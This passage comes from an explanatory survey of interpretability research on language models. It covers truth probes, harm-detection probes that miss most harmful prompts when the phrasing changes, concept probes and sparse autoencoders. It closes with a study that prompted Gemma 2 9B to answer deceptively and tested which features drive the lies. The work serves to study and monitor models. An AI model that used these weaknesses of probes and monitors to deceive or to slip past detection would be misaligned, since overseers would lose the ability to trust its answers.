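The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The probe could satisfy that term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9 give 1.45. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and someone has to decide that afterwards.

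Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also remained accurate with prompts that led a model to give wrong answers. This suggests that the probes could decode some correct information even when it did not determine the model's output.

However, a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For example, it can output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when a question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Any other yes-or-no property of the questions would work as well. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. When they added irrelevant words to the prompts at random, CCS sometimes learned to detect those words instead of the correct answer. CCS therefore depends on truth being more prominent in the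 activations than other properties that satisfy the loss.

### Negation and transfer

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised empirical and philosophical objections in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They found that probes trained on labeled true and false statements failed on statements containing "not". CCS probes also did poorly, even when their loss was low.

A small example can explain this failure. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, t and s. The number t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, while s is +1 if the sentence pairs two things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and −1 if not. For sentences without negation, t and s are always equal, so a probe can learn either one or their sum. For "Paris is not in France", t is −1 and s is +1. A probe that learned the sum outputs 0 for negated sentences, which doesn't distinguish true from false,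 and one that learned s is always wrong on them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found much the same arrangement in several language models, with one direction for truth and another that reverses under negation.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on Llama 2 with simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. Probes trained only on number comparisons were nearly perfect at classifying statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The two topics share hardly any vocabulary, so this transfer is much stronger evidence than accuracy on new statements about numbers. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer further, as expected from the example with t and s.

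They also tested whether the model used these directions when it labelled statements as true or false. Adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model read a false statement often made it treat the statement as true, and subtracting the direction often made it treat true statements as false. The most effective direction was the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Logistic regression classified statements about as well, but its directions had less effect on the model's answers. Park, Choe and Veitch described this difference between reading a concept and changing it.

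Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting probable text rather than truth, since true sentences tend to be more common in text. They included negated statements whose false versions were more probable, and the probes still classified them by truth. A direction that separated probable from improbable text also had much less influence on the model's labels than the probes' directions did.

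Levinstein and Herrmann raised a philosophical objection that is harder to answer. They noted that properties other than truth, such as being commonly believed, also reverse when a sentence is negated. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes can't separate truth from common belief, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, for which the two coincide. The difference matters most when a lie detector is used on topics people are often wrong about.

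Probes for moral judgements show similar limits. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on scenarios about duty, consequences, character, justice and common sense. The probes transferred unevenly between these categories, and one trained on common-sense cases performed close to chance on justice. The probes remained confident when they were wrong, so their confidence could not be used to detect scenarios unlike those they were trained on. Later checks showed that they relied partly on the wording of the test set's scenarios.

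### Harm probes on unfamiliar data

Developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests, because a linear probe costs almost nothing to run alongside a model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how well such probes work on prompts from a new source. They trained a linear-style classifier, a support vector machine, on the last layer's activation at the end of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from a collection of everyday instructions called Alpaca, and the harmful ones from one of two published sets. Some of the results were:

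| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | New harmless prompts (Dolly) | New harmful prompts (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% |

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so an accuracy of 29 per cent means the probe missed 71 per cent of them. The low figures partly depend on the probe's threshold, because a probe may score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones even if most of the harmful ones fall below the threshold. But the Gemma probe flagged 10 per cent of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful prompts, so a badly placed threshold probably does not fully explain the low figures.

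Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes, a much older method that counts how often words and short word sequences occur in harmful and harmless prompts and does not use the model's activations. On familiar data, its accuracy was between 84 and 100 per cent, and usually above 95. A probe's near-perfect score on these data is therefore no evidence that it has found a concept of harm in the model. The comparison used only familiar data, so it does not show how well naive Bayes would do on HarmBench.

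To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, such as making bread instead of a bomb. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the innocent ones correctly. Rephrasing the innocent prompts from two of the sets raised accuracy to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of the harmful training set. They also misclassified as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

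These results suggest flaws in the probes and their training data more than in the models. The harmful prompts in the training data differed from the harmless ones in style as well as in harm, so a classifier could learn to separate them by style instead. The activations may also contain a direction for harm that works across styles, as the truth directions did across topics. Finding it would require harmful and harmless prompts with the same phrasing.

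### Following a concept through a story

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built their training data in this way for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, someone announces that they aim to reach a million followers in the version with ambition, and says that they need the followers to see something in the version without it. The model also checked the labels, using a prompt that the researchers had refined until the model agreed with people on more than 90 per cent of at least 360 examples. Each concept had between 8,000 and 16,000 examples.

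Linear probes detected the concepts in all seven open models tested, and probes with fewer than 80 weights still did well. As controls, the researchers trained probes with shuffled labels or with activations from random input. To test whether a probe could follow a concept through a text, they generated 32-sentence stories in which the concept occurs only in the two sentences that link the three paragraphs, and ran the probe after every word. In an example with Llama 3 8B, the output of the ambition probe rises above 0.5 when the text implies ambition and falls again when the story moves on.

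Matching the sentence structure removes the shortcut that misled the harm probes, but the words still differ, and words like "aim" and "million" suggest ambition on their own. The probes performed near chance on the model's initial embeddings, but there they saw only the last word's embedding, so this result doesn't rule out that a classifier could detect ambition by counting all the words. Abdelwahab and colleagues describe a detected concept as what a model might be said to be "thinking" about. However, their probes detect the concept when the text mentions or implies it, and a model could encode that concept without using it in what it writes next.

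## Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2021–2026

To train a probe for ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues had to choose the concept and produce thousands of labelled examples of it. Training a sparse dictionary requires neither step, so it could reveal concepts that nobody has thought to label. Starting in 2021, researchers extended the method from word vectors to transformer activations, where they could also intervene.

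### Superposition

The simplest place to look for unlabelled concepts is a single hidden unit, or neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which one neuron is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Rotation explained why single coordinates of word vectors mean little, but it doesn't explain this neuron. Each neuron passes its own total through a non-linear function, so rotating the activations would change what the network computes. This gives some reason to expect training to align concepts with neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a different explanation, called superposition. A network may have more concepts to store than neurons, and may therefore store them along directions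 that are not quite at right angles.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts (legal language, DNA sequences and Korean). It can give each concept a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with 0.

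| Concepts in the text | Activation | Dot products | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Legal and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a text contains one concept, the readings are perfect. If it contains two, the readings for both fall by half, and if it contains all three, the activation is zero. When each concept occurs in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the others, only about 0.03 per cent of texts contain more than one. The network could avoid these errors by giving legal language and DNA a neuron each, but it would then miss Korean every time it occurred, in 1 per cent of texts. Superposition is therefore useful when concepts rarely occur together.

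Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this problem. The input x lists how strongly each concept is present. The network compresses it to a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

so the columns of W are the concept directions. They gave one network five concepts of differing importance and two dimensions. When all the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31, so an active concept produces weak false readings of its neighbours, which a negative b can push below zero. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

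A large model has room for far more concepts, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the researchers made the concepts in these experiments sparse and independent, and they warned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found, in a version of the toy model where all concepts matter equally, that a network can use superposition and still leave out some concepts, which no dictionary could then find in its activations.

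### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to undo superposition. It is the kind of small network that Subramanian and colleagues had trained on word vectors. For an activation x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation into a long list of codes, z, most of them zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each dictionary direction (a column of W_dec) by its code and adds up the results. Training minimises

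|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_j z_j,

which is the trade-off between error and sparsity familiar from sparse coding. Researchers call each unit of z, together with its direction, a feature.

This worked example uses the three directions above as both the encoder's weights and the dictionary. Every number in b_enc is −0.2, every number in b_dec is 0, and λ is 0.1. The activation is (1.1, 0.1), from a legal text with a little noise.

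1. The encoder takes the dot products of the activation with the three directions, which are 1.10, −0.46 and −0.64.
2. It adds −0.2 to each and applies the ReLU, so the codes are 0.9, 0 and 0.
3. The decoder multiplies (1, 0) by 0.9 and gets the reconstruction (0.9, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the loss is 0.14.

Back-propagation then adjusts all the weights slightly, and the process repeats for millions of activations.

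An encoder that computes the codes in one pass can get them wrong. For a text with both legal language and DNA, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and this encoder gives each concept a code of 0.3, while sparse coding with the same dictionary and λ gives each a code of 0.9. Changing the encoder's weights would not solve the problem, because no single set of weights gives the right codes both for every concept alone and for every pair. A later design called TopK removes the penalty that shrinks the codes. Instead, it keeps a fixed number of the largest codes and sets the rest to zero.

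### From BERT to Claude

The first of these dictionaries for a transformer was learned by sparse coding. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) objected that probes can only confirm structure a researcher already expects. They pooled activations from all 12 layers of a BERT model and learned a single dictionary for them, with non-negative codes.

One direction responded to the word "left". At the input it was equally active for all senses of the word, but by layer 4 it was much more active when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier given only this direction's activation separated the verb from the other uses with an F1 score of 96.5 (F1 combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of verbs it finds). A BERT model retrained to tag parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger 94.1. The dictionary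 found the distinction without labels, but the comparison favours the direction because its classifier handled only one word, while the taggers were built for all words.

Other directions were better examples of unexpected concepts. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which few linguists would have thought to probe for. The share of its 200 most activating inputs that fitted this description rose from zero at layer 6 to 64.5 per cent at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10.

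Yun and colleagues also tested a direction they had labelled "consecutive adjectives" on sentences they wrote themselves. The direction's code was 9.5 for the original example, a review that called an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling" and so on. The code was 9.2 with different words of praise, 8.2 with negative adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones, and 0 for an unrelated sentence. The differences suggest that the direction responds to strings of judgements in particular, so the label is slightly too broad. All of this evidence concerns what activates the directions. Yun and colleagues did not test whether changing them would change BERT's predictions.

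Two papers in 2023 made SAEs the standard method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues reported that their features scored higher on an automatic test of interpretability than those of comparable methods. In the version of this test that Chanin (2026) describes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, one language model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new text. A high score means that the label fits the inputs, but it does not measure how the feature affects the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues also made a claim about how the model uses the features, reporting that the features let them locate more finely what was responsible for a given behaviour.

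In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. Their main claim was again that people could interpret many of the features.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The best-known feature they found responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up, and it brought the bridge into conversations about other things. This shows that the feature can affect the output in a way that fits its label, but not that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. Turning a feature up that far produces activations that the model would rarely reach on its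 own.

### Changing a feature

The dictionary never reconstructs an activation exactly, which complicates editing a feature. In the worked example, the activation was (1.1, 0.1) and the reconstruction was (0.9, 0). If an experimenter switches off the legal feature and passes the new reconstruction, (0, 0), to the next layer, the edit also deletes the remainder, (0.2, 0.1), which the dictionary had failed to capture. A change in the output might then come from losing the feature or from losing the remainder. The experimenter can avoid this by subtracting only the feature's contribution, 0.9 × (1, 0), from the original activation, which leaves the remainder in place.

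Even a clean edit can mislead researchers about whether a model uses a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024). Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second sets the output but is 0 for every real input, so the output is always 0 and the model does not use the concept.

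Copying the part of the activation along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), from an input with the concept, (1, 0), to one without it, (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output from 0 to 0.5. The edit puts the concept into a channel that is normally inactive. An experimenter would conclude that the model uses the concept, even though the edit created the only connection between the concept and the output. As with erasure, the opposite error is also possible, when a removed feature's information still reaches the output by another route.

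### Comparisons with simpler methods

If each concept had its own feature, a probe trained on an SAE's codes should need only one or a few features, and the thousands of others could not affect its predictions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing such probes with ordinary ones trained on the raw activations. SAE probes that combined codes from a whole text seemed to have an advantage, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it shrank when the ordinary probes could also combine activations from the whole text.

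Chanin used a benchmark based on that study, with 113 labelled datasets. For a published SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B, probes averaged 76.3 per cent accuracy using a single feature and 80.0 per cent using five. So single features often correspond to labelled concepts to some degree, though usually far from perfectly.

In the same year, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites among the evidence that SAEs underperform on practical tasks. One such task is making a model answer in a chosen language. The simple method adds the difference between the average activations for two languages to the model's activations. On a 2026 benchmark that scores both the language and the relevance of the answers, this method scored 84.5 with Llama 3.1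 8B, and the equivalent method using SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods were applied at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

These comparisons are a fair test of whether SAEs are the best tool for a known concept. It isn't surprising that SAEs do worse than ordinary probes, because a probe is trained on labels for that concept, while an SAE is trained without labels to break down everything in the activations. Accuracy tests can't measure how well an SAE finds concepts that nobody has labelled, because scoring requires labels. But if an SAE represents familiar concepts poorly, that is a reason for caution about the unfamiliar ones it finds.

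### Different seeds and random directions

If the features are the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs differing only in their random starting weights learn different features. Arora and colleagues had earlier found more consistency in word vectors, where a large share of the directions recurred between runs.

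Some differences between training runs would be harmless. A dictionary can split one concept among several features, so one run might produce a single feature for legal language and another might produce separate features for contracts and court rulings, and both would be accurate. But someone who wants a complete list of a model's concepts would get a different list from each run. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a feature's label is correct, since the same training method may produce the same error twice.

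Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, and counted how many true directions had a close match in each dictionary.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types found almost none. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although its reconstructions accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions, so the problem was solvable. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.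 A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the true directions.

TopK's success also depended on the researchers setting it to keep 20 codes, the true average, but nobody knows the right number for a real language model. In another artificial test, summarised by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the directions when it kept 20 codes and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50.

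For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some part stayed random. One version never changed its random dictionary directions and trained only the rest. Another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third let the directions move during training, but only as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, the headline scores were:

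| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few codes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With scores this close, passing these tests is not enough to show that a dictionary is good. Trained dictionaries may still be better than random ones, because the version with limited movement leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to it. That is a large component in 2,304 dimensions, where random directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.1 with a given target.

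### Doubts about the benchmarks

The scores may be unreliable. Chanin checked six of the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used collection, against basic requirements for a measure of quality. Two tests failed the requirement that scores rise as an SAE trains. In one, the experimenter removes the features that matter most to a probe for one concept and checks that probes for related concepts still work. In the other, the experimenter removes features to stop a probe from relying on a false association, such as one between a profession and a gender. When the experimenter removed 500 features, scores on both tests fell during training.

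Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The accuracy of probes that use five codes hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.002 around a mean of 0.800. The test with related concepts had a standard deviation of 0.021 around a mean of only 0.094 when it removed 50 features, so a single run gives little information.

The hardest requirement was to tell similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts, and computed 34 scores for each. Only seven scores differed more between variants than expected by chance. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each random start. Developers usually compare designs by differences about this small, so some reported improvements are probably noise.

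Four of the seven reliable scores measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, but Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can do this well and still miss almost all the true directions. Two of the other three come from the probing benchmark with 113 datasets, which suggests that larger tests would make scores more reliable.

### Features that are almost always active

Defenders of SAEs have disputed some of the criticisms. One criticism is that many features are active on 10 to 50 per cent of all words, which seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary. These dense features are hard to label from the texts that activate them, and critics suspected that they were by-products of training.

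Sun and colleagues tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the dense features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE still learned many dense features. The cause must therefore be in the activations. Dense features also tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative, because an SAE's codes can't be negative, so it needs one feature for each sign.

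Some dense features have an obvious use, such as tracking how far a word is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every word. For others, the evidence of a use comes from interventions. The directions that affect the certainty of Gemma's predictions have almost no direct influence on the relative probabilities of words. They appear to work through a step that rescales each activation to a standard length before the final layer. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and only the first number affects the choice of words. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we set the second number to zero before scaling, it becomes (1, 0), so the first number is larger and the prediction is more certain. When Sun and colleagues held the scaling fixed, removing the directions had much less effect, as we would expect if they work through the rescaling.

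Another group of dense features seems to change meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature in a pair and had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts.

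These results are good evidence that many dense features are real and that the model uses some of them. However, removing other features in the same group as the certainty features had negligible effects. Features whose meaning depends on the text also fit poorly with the idea of a dictionary, in which each entry is supposed to have one meaning.

### Blaming the dictionary

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, accept that SAEs do poorly on unfamiliar data but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. Even when a concept has its own direction, interference from other concepts can prevent a linear probe from reading it reliably. In their example, 100 of a million possible concepts are active at a time. By their estimates, a method that searches for the best sparse codes could recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, while linear probes would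 need about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. These estimates are rough because they ignore unknown constants, but they suggest that superposition could make linear probes fail even when the concepts are recoverable.

SAEs are not linear, so their failures need another explanation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, using combinations of concepts that had not occurred in training, and found that most of the fault lay in the directions the SAE had learned. The one-pass encoder can also give wrong codes for combinations of concepts, even with the right dictionary, as the example of legal language and DNA showed. To separate the two causes, they kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for the best codes for each activation. This did not close the gap. When they gave the same search the true dictionary, it recovered the concepts almost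 perfectly.

The experiment changes one part at a time, so it shows where the problem is, but it doesn't fix it. An older way of learning dictionaries, which alternates between codes and directions, did better with few concepts but also failed with many. On real activations, combining a learned dictionary with a search for codes beat TopK SAEs on all eight sets of probing data for Gemma 2 2B, and beat probes on the raw activations for the much smaller Pythia 70M. No one has a true dictionary for a language model, so the most convincing part of the argument applies only to artificial data.

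### A truth probe taken apart

A dictionary can also help researchers examine a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the truth direction described by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. They asked which SAE features this probe depends on and whether the model's answers depend on the same ones. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements as true or false, and used an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20.

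They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the dot product w·d_j, where w is the probe's direction and d_j is the direction of feature j. This measures how strongly the probe's reading responds to that feature. The second used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature's code would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, a small overlap but more than the 0.61 expected by chance.

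Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones did, so the probe depends partly on features that matter little to the answer.

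The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive on any given input, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. The features that only the probe ranked highly are a better comparison, and the gap between them and the shared features is smaller in the more careful tests. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent.

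Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the experiment does not show that the direction is irrelevant to the model. The mistake was to judge features by their angle to the probe, which ignores how active they are. A feature with a dot product of 0.9 and a typical code of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with a dot product of 0.3 and a code of 2 adds 0.6. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contributions to the reading, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. Only three of these features were among the 16 best aligned with the probe.

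Ranking features by the output's sensitivity to them alone worked no better. Removing the top 16 features in that ranking flipped only 5.4 per cent of answers, perhaps because a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change and removing a feature is a large one.

Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest, either. In one test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features influence which of the two words the model writes, but the experiment can't establish that they carry out the deception. Its main results come from one model, layer and dictionary, and from one task with two possible answers.
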